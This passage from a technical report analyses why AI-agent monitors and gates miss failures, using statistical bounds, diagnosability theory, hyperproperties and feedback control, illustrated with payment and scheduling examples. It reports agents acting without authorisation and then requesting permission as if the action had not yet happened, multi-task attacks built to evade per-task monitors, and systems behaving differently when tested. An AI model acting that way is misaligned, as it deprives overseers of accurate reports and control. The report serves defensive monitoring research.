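An observation that is likelier under failure than under correct work makes this sum larger, and one that is likelier under correct work makes it smaller. The sum is therefore greatest when *A* contains exactly the observations for which *F*(*o*) is greater than *C*(*o*). Statisticians call that greatest value the total variation distance between the two distributions, so for every monitor

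detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(*F*, *C*)

A monitor that decides partly by chance cannot beat the bound, because its rates are averages of the rates of monitors that do not.

The distance is 1 when failures and correct work never produce the same observation, and 0 when both produce the same distribution of observations. At 0, a monitor's detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. To catch 30% of failures, it would also have to flag 30% of correct work, which is no better than flagging 30% of cases at random.

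### Stopping 2,040 payments to catch 40

Suppose the company makes 10,000 payments, of which 100 are faulty. In 40 of the faulty cases, the goods never arrived. The gate receives no delivery records, and the records it does receive for these 40 payments all show an approved supplier of office goods, a new invoice number, and an amount between 1,000 and 5,000. The records of 2,000 correct payments show the same three things. Assume that nothing else in the records helps identify the faulty payments.

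A rule that blocks this type of record stops 2,040 payments to catch the 40 faulty ones, which are only 2% of the total, while a rule that allows it misses all 40. Blocking half of the payments at random would catch about 20 faulty ones and stop about 1,000 correct ones, which is still 2% faulty. A trained classifier or a language model given the same record would do no better. If the gate also received the warehouse's delivery notes, it could easily identify the 40 faulty payments.

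The total variation distance makes this situation look better than it is. Suppose that no correct payment shares a record with any of the other 60 faulty ones. A monitor that blocks only those 60 has a detection rate of 60% and no false alarms. If it also blocks the ambiguous type, its detection rate rises to 100% and its false-alarm rate to 20%, because 2,000 of the 9,900 correct payments are of that type. The difference between the two rates grows from 60 to 80 percentage points, which attains the bound of about 0.80, so the second monitor is better by this measure. Most accounts departments would prefer the first, because the second blocks 2,000 correct payments to catch 40 more faulty ones. The bound limits the difference between the two rates, but it does not depend on how rare failures are or how much each error costs.

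### Missed failures that were in the record

If a monitor misses 40 failures, another monitor might still have caught them, because the first monitor's rules may have ignored the relevant part of the record. A rule that reads only the supplier and the amount uses only part of the observation. Dropping the other fields can reduce the total variation distance but never increase it.

Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, had AI agents write programs to carry out tasks, together with checks that would run alongside the programs. They then changed something in the environment and counted the failures the checks missed. In one test, OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote programs that compile a daily report from several simulated apps. The checks in 16 of these programs missed 95% of the failures. The researchers repeated the test with 16 new programs, this time telling Codex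 that only a broken check would call it back. The new checks caught every failure.

The checks therefore had access to evidence of the failures. A model wrote these checks, so they are not hand-written rules in this report's sense, but they stayed fixed while the programs ran, and a human author can just as easily leave out a field. Better rules were all that was needed here, but they would not have helped with the 40 payments above. An operator can find out whether better rules would help by searching the full record for anything that distinguishes past failures from correct work.

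### Failures that show up later

Some failures look the same as correct work at first and differ only later. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) divides violations into those that monitors detect at once, those they can detect only after the system has evolved for a while, and those they can never detect. Its example of the last kind is a coding agent whose monitors count destructive operations but do not record their targets. If the agent starts deleting things from the main branch instead of a scratch branch, at the same rate as before, the count does not change. Adding more monitors of the same kind or taking readings more often would not reveal the switch.

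Engineers have studied the delayed case since the 1990s, for machines whose faults they cannot observe directly. *Equivalence of Decentralized Observation, Diagnosis, and Control Problems in Discrete-event Systems* (2022) credits the first work on this problem to Sampath and colleagues, who published *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* in 1995. In their setting, a system produces a sequence of events, and the monitor receives only some of them. Write *O*(*u*) for the part of a run *u* that the monitor receives. A fault is diagnosable if there is a number *m* such that

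for every run *s* that ends with the fault, and every continuation *t* of at least *m* events, every run *u* with *O*(*u*) = *O*(*st*) also contains the fault

In words, once *m* events have followed the fault, no fault-free run could have produced the same record, so the monitor can raise an alarm with certainty. If the fault is not diagnosable, then for any *m* some faulty run continues for at least *m* events after the fault and still produces the same record as a fault-free one. *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components* (2015) points out that Sampath and colleagues also assumed that the system never enters a loop of unobservable events. Otherwise, it could run forever after the fault without giving the monitor anything new to observe.

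Suppose the agent confuses two approved suppliers with similar names and pays the wrong one. The record looks the same as for a correct payment. Weeks later, the unpaid supplier sends a reminder. An early reminder proves little, because a supplier may send one while a correct payment is still on its way, as Harlow Paper did. But a supplier that had been paid would not send a reminder two months after the payment. The fault is therefore diagnosable, with a delay of about two months, if the monitor receives the company's mail and every unpaid supplier eventually sends a late reminder, but not if some never ask for their money.

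The length of the delay matters as much as whether the fault ever becomes visible. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, illustrates this with four small systems in which an observer cannot record the error itself and cannot detect it at the moment it happens. In two of the systems, an observer can always detect the error within a fixed number of steps. In another, an observer will always detect it eventually, but there is no limit on how long that may take. In the last, an observer can never tell faulty runs from normal ones.

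A gate is useful only if detection is immediate. A monitor that reads the record afterwards can detect a problem later, as long as the damage can still be undone. *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components* gives an example in which engineers want to detect a power supply failure before the backup battery runs out. For a payment, the equivalent time limit might be the period in which the bank can still recall the money. Late records leave less of this time, and *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems with Delayed Observations* (2026) extends the theory to that case.

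Partial observation also weakens a guarantee from the theory of safety properties. Every run that violates a safety property has a bad prefix, a finite sequence of steps after which the violation is certain. An observer who has seen every step can recognize the violation at that point, but a monitor with a partial record may be unable to distinguish the run from one in which nothing went wrong.

### Tasks that differ in one fact

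*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) introduces CAPE-Bench, a benchmark of matched tasks for studying what monitors can detect in AI agents. It has 24 task templates, covering jobs such as exporting data and granting access. Each task comes in two versions that differ in a single fact, such as a line of policy, a message from an owner or the status of a ticket. That fact determines whether a critical action is authorised. Both versions use the same instructions, tools and random seed. The tools are simulated, so the agents cannot do real damage.

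In one task, the finance department wants a monthly cloud bill of $8,240 brought below $5,000. Shutting down a development cluster, a group of servers that costs $3,400 a month, would be enough. In the unauthorised version, the agent looks up the cluster and reads that another team has reserved it for a customer demonstration and that nobody may stop it. The command to stop the cluster is the same in both versions, so a rule that checks only the command cannot distinguish them.

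Fayyazi and colleagues prove that no monitor can do better than chance before the deciding fact appears. The agent starts with the same text in both versions, so with the same random seed it takes the same first action. It gets the same result because the deciding fact has not come up yet, so its second action is also the same. This continues until the step that brings up the fact. Until then, anything a monitor could calculate from the run has the same distribution in both versions, including the model's activations, which depend only on the text and the model's fixed weights.

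The researchers checked this with four open-weight models. They measured how often a monitor scores a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen authorised action, where guessing would give 0.5. Scores were between 0.48 and 0.51 before the deciding fact appeared and between 0.77 and 0.95 afterwards. Given the proof, the earlier scores had to be close to 0.5 if the two versions matched, so they mainly confirm that the researchers had introduced no other difference. To stop these early violations, a gate would have to look up the fact itself.

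Once the deciding fact is in the text, a simple classifier can use it to detect violations. Fayyazi and colleagues trained one on everything the agent had read and written up to its decision, and it scored 0.945 at telling violations from the same actions when authorised. Depending on the model, agents went ahead without authorisation in 2% to 13% of the runs in which they had already read the deciding fact. A fixed rule might catch some of these violations if the harness passes tool results to the monitor and the fact arrives in a predictable form. For example, code can match the words "stop allowed: no" in the cluster's record, but it would be much harder to write a rule for a colleague's objection in an email.

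Agents in these tests sometimes acted first and asked for permission afterwards. An annotator examined a sample of 110 runs and found such late requests in 61. In 51 of those, the request was worded as if the action had not happened yet. A manager who receives only the request cannot tell this failure from correct work, but a monitor in the harness can, because the log of completed calls shows that the cluster has already stopped. A rule that searches the log before forwarding a permission request would need only a few lines of code.

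### Matching records over many tasks

A monitor that receives a long series of records might seem to have a better chance than one that judges a single action. Wu and colleagues prove that the length of the series makes no difference if the records match throughout. They consider an agent that works through many tasks without supervision, and an attacker who spreads the parts of an attack over several of them. The monitor examines everything it receives about each task, then clears its own memory before the next. Suppose that the whole series of observations has the same joint distribution under attack as in a matching series of harmless work. Then the probability of an alarm is the same in both cases, for each task and for the series as a whole:

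P(at least one alarm | attack) = P(at least one alarm | harmless work)

A monitor that catches 95% of such attacks would therefore also raise an alarm on 95% of the harmless series. This is the earlier bound with a total variation distance of zero, applied to a whole series instead of a single record. It holds however sophisticated the monitor is, and it would hold even if the monitor kept its memory, because the attack and harmless records would still be identical.

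The proposition depends on a demanding condition. Wu and colleagues do not claim that their own test of a divided attack meets it, because the agent may recall the earlier parts from memory when the attack takes effect, which would put them in the monitor's input. They also show that a monitor with additional evidence can catch every attack without false alarms, but this follows almost directly from their premise that the evidence appears in every attack and never in harmless work.

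Their experiments show how little a monitor achieves without the relevant record. They designed 1,000 attacked series of tasks with no suspicious wording or addresses. In most of them, the only sign of a violation was in records kept across tasks, such as an earlier rejection of the same request. With no defence, 97.6% of the attacks succeeded, and adding the defence that examines each task separately did not change that figure. The attacks were built to evade that kind of defence, so the result does not indicate how often this would happen in practice.

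The condition also requires the series to match as a whole, which is much stronger than requiring each record to look ordinary. Each of the five payments of 4,800 to Harlow Paper was unremarkable, but five in a row may be rare in honest work. If the individual records match but the series does not, a monitor that compares the records could detect the difference.

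## Failures visible only by comparing runs

The five payments to Harlow Paper leave evidence in the log because all five took place. Some failures can be recognised only by comparing one run with another, and the other run may never have happened.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a scheduling assistant. A user asks it to find a time for a team meeting and lets it share which calendar slots are free, but not why the others are busy. Suppose slots 10 and 11 are both free, and the assistant offers slot 10 when a busy slot elsewhere in the calendar holds an ordinary meeting, but slot 11 when that busy slot holds a confidential interview. Neither message mentions an interview, but a colleague who knew the pattern could infer one from the offer of slot 11. A gate that checks that offer would allow it, because slot 11 is free and the assistant may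 share free slots.

### Requirements on sets of runs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines such requirements in general terms. An ordinary requirement, such as the payment cap, divides individual runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones, so it can be represented as the set of acceptable runs. A hyperproperty divides whole systems in the same way. Since a system can be described by the set of runs it can produce, a hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs. One example in the paper is a mean response time below one second across all runs. A slow run is acceptable if enough of the others are fast, so judging it requires knowing their response times too.

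For the scheduling assistant, write low(*t*) for the request and other inputs that may freely influence run *t*, hi(*t*) for the sensitive context, which here is the full calendar, and obs(*t*) for what the assistant discloses. The policy supplies two functions. *D* picks out the part of the context that the purpose authorises, which is whether each slot is free. *α* keeps the parts of the disclosure that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered and any reason given, and drops the rest. An agent with the set of runs *S* meets the purpose requirement if, for every *t* and *t*′ in *S*,

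low(*t*) = low(*t*′) and *D*(hi(*t*)) = *D*(hi(*t*′)) ⇒ *α*(obs(*t*)) = *α*(obs(*t*′))

Two runs with the same request and the same free slots must lead to the same offer. The assistant breaks this requirement because its offers differ between two runs that have the same request and free slots but a different hidden reason.

Clarkson and Schneider call this kind of requirement 2-safety because two finite runs are enough to prove a violation. In general, any violation of a *k*-safety requirement can be proved with *k* finite runs. Ordinary safety properties, whose violations show in a single run, are the case *k* = 1.

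### Why one run is never enough

Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor which judges each run separately and never raises a false alarm detects no violation of the purpose requirement. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any run *t* and imagine an agent that can produce only *t*. The only pair to compare is *t* with itself.
2. A run discloses the same thing as itself, so this agent meets the requirement. That is true whatever *t* contains, including an offer of slot 11.
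3. An alarm on *t* would therefore be a false alarm for this agent. A monitor that never raises false alarms must stay silent on *t* and, since *t* could be any run, on every run.
4. An agent that violates the requirement also produces its runs one at a time, and the monitor stays silent on each of them.

The proof holds however the monitor reaches its verdict, so it covers a language model as well as a hand-written rule. It requires only that the verdict depend on the current run alone. A monitor with a log of past runs might find an earlier run with the same free slots and a different reason, and could then compare the two offers.

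The theorem matters only if the assistant has some freedom in what it discloses. If another rule required it to offer the earliest free slot, any two permitted runs with the same free slots would make the same offer. A monitor could then enforce the policy by checking each run against that rule.

Requiring no false alarms is very strict, because an alarm counts as false if any compliant agent could have produced the same run, however unlikely. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) separates this logical limit from the statistical one, which depends on how often failures and correct work produce the same record. In Xu's tests, an assistant answering a customer's question about a personal detail sometimes gives another customer's data. If it gives "O+", a blood type, as the customer's delivery address, the reply doesn't strictly prove a leak, but a monitor would be right to flag it.

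A 20-line rule that checked whether the answer was a possible value for the requested field caught every leak of this kind without false alarms. Nine language models, ranging up to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 60.9% balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of leaks caught and the share of clean answers passed), compared with 50% for guessing. These models are old, and one added sentence telling them to check the type of value raised the average for seven of them from 58.9% to 83.8%.

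### Ways around the limit

One option is to accept false alarms. A monitor could block every disclosure once the assistant has read why a slot is busy, but that would stop nearly all of the assistant's useful replies.

The alternative is to compare runs, either during deployment or in an offline audit. Clarkson and Schneider proved that any *k*-safety requirement on a system can be turned into an ordinary safety property of *k* copies running side by side. A fixed rule can therefore do the comparison:

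```
offer1 = run the assistant on the real calendar
offer2 = run it again with the same free slots but different reasons
if offer1 and offer2 differ:   alarm
```

The second run roughly doubles the number of model calls and needs simulated tools so that it does not send a second message. Xu also warns that a system that recognises the extra run as a test may behave differently.

An operator can also prevent the violation instead of detecting it. Pandey and colleagues suggest generating each disclosure from the authorised information alone. Here, the part of the system that writes the offer would receive a copy of the calendar without the reasons. This requires an extra execution, and the system may make a worse choice without the reasons.

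### What each added view covers

Pandey and colleagues arrange monitors on a ladder of eight views, from P0 to P7, and add an intermediate step, P5+. Each view includes everything in the one before. They also divide failures of authorisation into eight classes, and each step after P0 covers one more:

| View | What it adds | Failure class it newly covers |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | Only the current action | None |
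| P1 | An approximation of the user's intent | Actions outside the user's task |
| P2 | Data labels and a purpose label | Purpose violations that the label reveals |
| P3 | A record of where data came from | Outputs drawn from forbidden sources |
| P4 | The consent that applies to each action | Single disclosures beyond that consent |
| P5 | Delegated authority and its renewal | Use of authority that nobody has revalidated |
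| P5+ | Running totals across the run | Disclosures that exceed consent only when combined |
| P6 | Transfers of data between domains | Labelled data reaching an output, with some false alarms |
| P7 | Comparison of separate runs | Disclosures that depend on unauthorised context |

The researchers checked the ladder on small models of agents. They used a solver to search for failures that each view would miss, and its results matched an exhaustive search for all 72 combinations of view and class. The order of the middle rows depends on how the researchers divided the classes, but the last row does not, because the theorem applies to every view limited to a single run.

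They then placed six existing guardrails on the ladder based on their published designs, without running the software. Asking a person to approve each tool call covers none of the eight classes. Task Shield, which compares each action with the user's goal, covers one. RTBAS covers three and CaMeL five, while Fides and SAFEFLOW, which track labelled data, cover seven. None of the six compares runs. These placements are generous because a bug could make any of the systems perform worse than its design. Even Fides and SAFEFLOW would let the scheduling assistant's offers through, because the hidden reason only influences which free slot the assistant picks and no labelled data appears in the offer.

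### A failure that a single-run guard removed

Pandey and colleagues also tested a live agent, but on a failure that a monitor can detect in a single run. The agent, the open-weight model Qwen3-30B, worked on a calendar task in which the user had consented to a limited total amount of disclosure. Each disclosure was acceptable alone, but several together could exceed the limit. The agent exceeded it in 22 of 60 runs without a guard, and in 20 of 60 with a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose. Chance could easily explain that difference.

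A third guard kept a running total and refused any disclosure that would exceed the limit. It left no failures in 60 runs and blocked nothing in 120 control runs. This guard works like the supplier total in the invoice gate, so the result supports fixed rules with memory. The result is not evidence for the theorem, which concerns failures that no total within one run can reveal. A second agent, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

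To test the purpose requirement itself, the researchers audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 offline. They kept the free slots the same, varied only the hidden reason, and found no leak in 80 runs. Their first analysis had reported a leak, but when they read the raw outputs, they found that both conditions offered identical slots. The apparent signal came from a program that counted a word and so measured an incidental difference in phrasing, which *α* should have dropped.

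### Showing a judge one run, then two

The theorem does not settle how model judges behave in practice, since a judge may raise false alarms. Pandey and colleagues gave nine language models ten versions of the scheduling case, three times each. The judges first assessed each action separately. Eight approved every action in all 30 trials, and the ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in three. Kimi also blocked an action in one of 30 trials of a harmless control, so its three blocks probably reflect general caution. All nine blocked an obvious violation, forwarding information to an outsider, in every one of 30 trials.

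When the same models received both runs together, eight flagged the violation in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17. The paper gives no false-alarm count for this part of the test, so some models might also have flagged harmless pairs.

Xu's experiment includes harmless pairs and separates the effect of seeing a second run from the effect of being told to compare. The leaked values looked just as plausible as the correct ones. Models told to imagine a second run and apply a comparison rule scored 50.4% balanced accuracy, no better than guessing. Their imagined run matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. With a real second run but no rule, they averaged 65.8%, and with both they reached 90.0%.

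### Why randomness leaves only statistical evidence

A language model usually samples its output, so the assistant might offer slot 10 on one run and slot 11 on the next with exactly the same calendar. Two different offers then prove nothing. The requirement has to be about probabilities instead:

P(offer | request, free slots, reason) = P(offer | request, free slots)

Pandey and colleagues prove that no monitor can tell from one run, for every possible agent, whether the agent is compliant or leaking. They also prove that comparing more runs never brings certainty, because either kind of agent could have produced any finite sample. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *PACE* about agents that handle secrets.

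An auditor first needs to know how much the agent varies by itself. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, measure this by repeating a run with nothing changed and counting how many results differ. They call that share the floor. A comparison is informative only if it finds more differences than the floor, but a leak need not produce any extra ones. Suppose the assistant offers slot 10 in 50% of runs when the hidden event is an ordinary meeting and in 60% when it is an interview, and otherwise offers slot 11. Two runs with different reasons disagree with probability

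0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5

which is also how often two runs with the ordinary meeting disagree. Counting disagreements would never reveal this leak. The auditor has to estimate how often each offer occurs under each reason and compare the frequencies.

Xu proves that detecting a difference of size *ε* requires a number of runs per condition proportional to 1/*ε*², so a difference half as large requires four times as many runs. In the example, the true difference is 10 percentage points (*ε* = 0.1). With 100 runs for each reason, chance typically shifts the measured difference by about 7 points, so the true difference is hard to distinguish from noise. With 400 runs each, the typical shift falls to 3.5 points.

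Larger effects take far fewer runs to detect. In another of Xu's tests, the assistant reworded its answers freely, and each leaked value came from a pool of four. A leak stayed hidden only if every run produced the same value by chance, which has probability 1/4 for two runs and 1/64 for four. Seven models that compared only the stated value scored 88.4% with two runs, 99.3% with four and 99.8% with eight.

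Details that seem irrelevant can also make two runs differ. Bounite and Iklassov found that changing a random seed in the software around an agent altered up to 17% of the verdicts in a security benchmark, because the seed changed the order in which the agent's tools were listed. Reordering the same evidence also led six of seven model judges to change their decisions on 17% to 91% of 98 proposed actions, depending on the judge. A fixed rule that checks whether a supplier appears anywhere on a list gives the same answer however the list is ordered.

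An auditor who cannot rerun the agent has to search its logs for comparable runs. This is feasible when the permitted context is a short list of free slots, since many weeks will match exactly. It is much harder when the context includes continuous quantities, which may never match exactly. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, cites a proof by Shah and Peters that, without further assumptions, a test with a guaranteed false-alarm rate has no useful power to detect dependence on information outside such a context.

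### Choosing what to compare

Two published guards outside the group of six compare runs, but they look for planted instructions, not leaks of private context. *MELON* (2025) describes a guard that runs the agent again with the user's task replaced by a neutral prompt. If the agent still makes similar tool calls, the instruction probably came from something it read. *AttriGuard* (2026) describes one that replays each proposed call with the influence of outside text weakened, to test whether the agent would still make it.

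A difference between runs shows what influenced an action, but not whether the user allowed that influence. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay Alice without supplying her account number. The agent has to look the number up, so outside text should influence the payment. In the paper's matched tests, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In the scheduling case, *D* specifies which influences are allowed, but someone has to write it for each task.

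The choice of *α* matters just as much. Xu tested answers that could leak data either in the requested field or in a passing remark. Models that compared only the field caught 99.7% of leaks in the field and 1.4% of leaks in the remark, and flagged 0.9% of clean answers. When told to flag any difference, they caught 90.4% of leaks in the remark but also flagged 75.7% of clean answers.

### Messages without the private state behind them

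Many monitors cannot make these comparisons because they receive an agent's messages but not the private information the agent had when it wrote them. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a passive monitor generally cannot determine how much private information the messages carry, even if it knows their exact distribution and how an honest agent would behave.

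Suppose half of all weeks include a confidential interview. One assistant chooses between slots 10 and 11 by tossing a coin, while another offers slot 11 exactly when there is an interview. Both offer each slot half the time. Only the second assistant's offers reveal whether there is an interview, but if interviews occur at random, a list of offers alone doesn't show which assistant made it.

An operator could see the difference in a trusted record that pairs each message with the private state behind it. The operator can also restrict the messages. In the team's test, an agent sent incident reports to one of 16 destinations. Replacing each free-text message with a standard code for its destination left every routing decision unchanged and removed nearly all the private information, because the task determined the correct code. Allowing only slot numbers would not be enough for the scheduling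 assistant, because the choice between 10 and 11 leaks the private information. The harness would also have to choose the slot itself, for example by always sending the earliest free one.

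## The argument from feedback control

A monitor cannot react to something that never reaches it. Control engineers have a general version of this point, which comes from studying how to keep a quantity near a target while outside influences, called disturbances, push it away. A heater that runs for an hour each morning, however warm the room is, works in open loop. A thermostat works in closed loop, also called feedback, because it measures the room's temperature and switches the heater accordingly. Feedforward measures the disturbance itself before it has an effect, as when a heater turns up because an outdoor thermometer reads below freezing.

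*Physical AI* (2026) recommends open-loop control when a system and its surroundings behave repeatably enough, when no feedback is available, or when a manoeuvre is too fast for a sensor to help. But an open-loop controller cannot correct errors that become observable only after it has started to act.

### The argument in steps

Applied to a fixed rule-based monitor, the argument runs as follows:

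1. During deployment, disturbances occur that the monitor's designer did not foresee, such as a changed tool or a wrong record.
2. The monitor's verdict depends only on its observation.
3. If a disturbance leaves the observation unchanged, it leaves the verdict unchanged too.
4. The monitor therefore neither catches that disturbance nor corrects its effects.

Steps 2 and 3 follow from treating the monitor as a function of what it receives, so they hold for any monitor, including one that adapts as it runs. The detection bound is the statistical version of this limit, and *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) proves the same limit for yes-or-no verdicts.

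Step 1 matters less than it seems to, because foreseeing a disturbance is different from sensing it. The 5,000 cap stops a payment of 7,300 whether the cause is a misread digit, a fraud or a bug nobody foresaw. Conversely, knowing that the payment tool could switch from dollars to pounds does not help detect the switch if the gate receives only a number. Foresight matters when a disturbance changes the record but no rule covers the change, because the monitor can then sense the disturbance and lacks only a rule for it.

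The four steps apply control theory, but parts of the argument have appeared in recent work on agents. The closest is *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026), which studies drift, where an agent's behaviour gradually moves away from what the operator approved while each action remains permitted. Fernandez proves that nobody can determine from a gate's violation signal alone whether a run still counts as approved behaviour. The proof assumes that the gate's rules judge each action by itself and that approved behaviour depends on the run as a whole. The second assumption is needed because an ordinary rule can decide some questions exactly, such as whether an agent has used a banned tool.

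In one of the paper's simulations, the share of an agent's actions that only read or queried data fell from 72% to 26%, while writing and sending rose from 20% to 70%. The gate raised no alarm, but it had no opportunity to, because the two tools it forbade were not among the six the simulated agent could use, and the agent never came near the gate's other limit, on how far it could delegate work.

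Fernandez's conclusion that no rule-based system could tell the early behaviour from the late behaviour holds only for rules without memory. Sending made up 3 of the 50 early actions and 19 of the 50 late ones, so a rule that counts the sends in the last 50 actions and raises an alarm above ten would separate them. The paper's own remedy similarly compares recent actions with a fixed snapshot of the agent's early behaviour, and it detected each type of drift within 9 to 258 steps. With a fixed alarm threshold, this remedy would nearly be a fixed rule-based monitor itself.

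Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, also write that rule-based guardrails cannot detect drift. In one of their examples, an agent makes five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination. The risk isn't visible in any single transfer, but keeping a running total stops them. They propose allowing an action only if the agent's estimated capacity to act correctly exceeds an estimated bound on "unobserved risk" by some margin. They have not yet measured how well this works. Their estimates come from logs of the agent's past actions and the outcomes, so the risk they call unobserved is mostly risk that can't be seen in any single action. A disturbance that did not affect those logs would not change the estimates.

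### An error that grows while the gate stays silent

Suppose the payment tool looks up each supplier's bank account in a directory with several thousand entries. The gate receives the supplier, the invoice number and the amount, but not the account number. One day, a faulty import starts garbling ten account numbers a day. Write *x*(*t*) for the number of wrong entries on day *t*, in hundreds, starting from zero:

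*x*(*t*+1) = *a*·*x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*) + *w*

Here *w* = 0.1 is the disturbance, *u*(*t*) is whatever correction someone makes, and *a* is the share of existing errors that would survive to the next day without correction.

| Arrangement | *a* | *u*(*t*) | Error after 50 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Feedback | 1 | −0.5*x*(*t*) | 0.2 |
| Feedforward on half of *w* | 1 | −0.05 | 2.5 |
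| No correction, but errors fade | 0.9 | 0 | 0.99 |

With no correction, the directory contains 500 wrong entries after 50 days. A request to pay Harlow Paper has the same three arguments whether its account number is right or wrong, so the gate gives the same verdict on day 50 as on day 1.

As an example of feedback, suppose a clerk checks the directory against the suppliers' own details each day and repairs half of the wrong entries. The error then settles at 0.2, or 20 wrong entries, which is the solution of *x* = 0.5*x* + 0.1. The clerk does not need to know about the faulty import. If the import began garbling 20 numbers a day instead of 10, the same routine would hold the error at 40 entries.

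To illustrate feedforward control, suppose half of the garbled numbers arrive in a file the operator knows is unreliable. Each day the operator checks that file and repairs its five errors before they enter the directory. The other five still get in, so after 50 days the directory contains 250 errors. Nobody learns that the correction is incomplete, because nobody measures the directory itself.

In the last row, software replaces a tenth of the directory each night with fresh copies from the suppliers. It picks the entries without regard to whether they are right, so on average it removes a tenth of the errors. The total approaches but never exceeds 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, or 100 wrong entries, even though nobody has looked for an error. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, include this exception in their account of open-loop systems, where disturbances accumulate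 without limit "unless the plant is intrinsically stable" (the plant is the system under control). Step 4 is therefore a claim about the monitor, since the system may recover without the monitor's help.

The equation is only an illustration, and real agents could resemble any of these rows. An agent that begins each run with fresh data probably loses many of its earlier errors, while one that saves notes and acts on them later may keep its errors. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) describes an outdated memory record at step 3 that leads to a failure at step 18. Errors may also cause further errors. If *a* = 1.1, the equation gives an error of about 116 after 50 days, or 11,600 wrong entries, which is more than the directory contains.

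Feedback can correct only the errors that its measurements detect. Suppose the clerk compares the directory with a backup instead, and 100 entries have been garbled identically in both, so the clerk never finds them. The total settles at 120 wrong entries, but the clerk's daily count settles at 20, just as it would with a sound backup. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) uses the term "fail-plausible" for agent failures in which the observer receives a counterfeit signal instead of no signal. These failures can be harder to notice than a missing report because nothing prompts anyone to look further.

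### What a measurement is worth

A theorem from physics puts a limit on what feedback can gain from a measurement. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, first stated it in 2000. They measure uncertainty by entropy. If a system is in state *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy in bits is

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a known outcome has none. The mutual information *I*(*X*;*C*) is the number of bits that the controller's state *C* carries about the state of the system. If Δ*H* is the entropy that control removes, then

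Δ*H*(closed loop) ≤ Δ*H*(open loop) + *I*(*X*;*C*)

The open-loop term is the most uncertainty that the available actions could remove without any measurement. Each bit the controller measures lets it remove at most one more bit of uncertainty.

Their example is a system that is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1. The controller wants state 0 and can either leave the state alone or flip it. Without a measurement, neither action helps, because the state is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 afterwards. With a perfect sensor, the controller flips the state only when it is 1, so one bit of measurement removes the one bit of uncertainty and the system always ends in state 0.

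Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, extend the example to a sensor that makes mistakes. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the controller ends in the wrong state 10% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

so the controller has removed about 0.53 bits, which is also exactly how much the sensor measured. A sensor that is right nine times out of ten supplies only about half of the information that a perfect one would.

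Less uncertainty does not always mean a better result. A sensor that is wrong every time also carries a full bit of information. A controller that trusted its readings would always end in state 1, the wrong state, with no uncertainty left. Touchette and Lloyd call the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite for control, which is a weaker claim than calling it sufficient.

The theorem holds for both linear and nonlinear systems. Applying it to an agent requires specifying the possible states, their probabilities and the effects of each action. This is feasible for a single fact, such as whether someone has altered Harlow Paper's account number, and the theorem then gives a number. Nobody can specify all this for an agent's behaviour as a whole, so in that case the theorem supports the general idea that better correction needs more information but cannot be used to calculate how much.

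The argument also has an important exception, because an action that merges several states into one can reduce entropy without any information about the state. Suppose the controller gains a third action, which sets the state to 0 whatever it was before. This removes the whole bit of entropy without any measurement. The theorem still holds, because the open-loop term is now one bit instead of zero. Touchette and Lloyd explain that their original example needs information only because its two actions are reversible.

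### Limits that work without detection

Restoring data from a backup is an action of this kind. If the company overwrites its directory with a trusted copy every ten days, the number of wrong entries never rises above 100, even with *a* = 1. Nobody has to check whether any entries were wrong. But the restore also erases correct changes, so if a supplier moved to a new bank last week, the directory will list its old account number again. Restoring the directory does nothing about payments that have already gone to the wrong account, and it is useless if the trusted copy is wrong.

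Expiring credentials limit harm and require only a clock. Suppose a thief steals a key that works for one hour, and the gate allows at most 5,000 per payment and three payments in any ten minutes. The thief can take at most 90,000 in 18 payments, even if nobody notices the theft. But expiry does little to limit fast damage, such as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

A spending cap works whatever the reason for the spending. If the agent pays from an account that holds 20,000, the company can lose at most 20,000 from it, through error or fraud. Marín and Chaudhary cite a laboratory deployment in which agents ran in a loop for nine days, consuming resources throughout. A fixed computing budget would have stopped them without anyone recognising the loop. A cap requires a running total of the money spent, but no check on whether the spending is correct, so it will also stop legitimate payments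 once the money runs out. It also matters where the money is counted. A limit at the bank still holds if the payment tool switches to pounds, because the bank counts the money that actually leaves.

Permissions go further by removing a type of action altogether. An agent without permission to send email cannot send a harmful one, and enforcing this requires no knowledge of the agent's earlier actions. But *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent permitted both to read a database and to send email can leak the data by reading it and then emailing it, and access control cannot distinguish that sequence from harmless use of the same two permissions.

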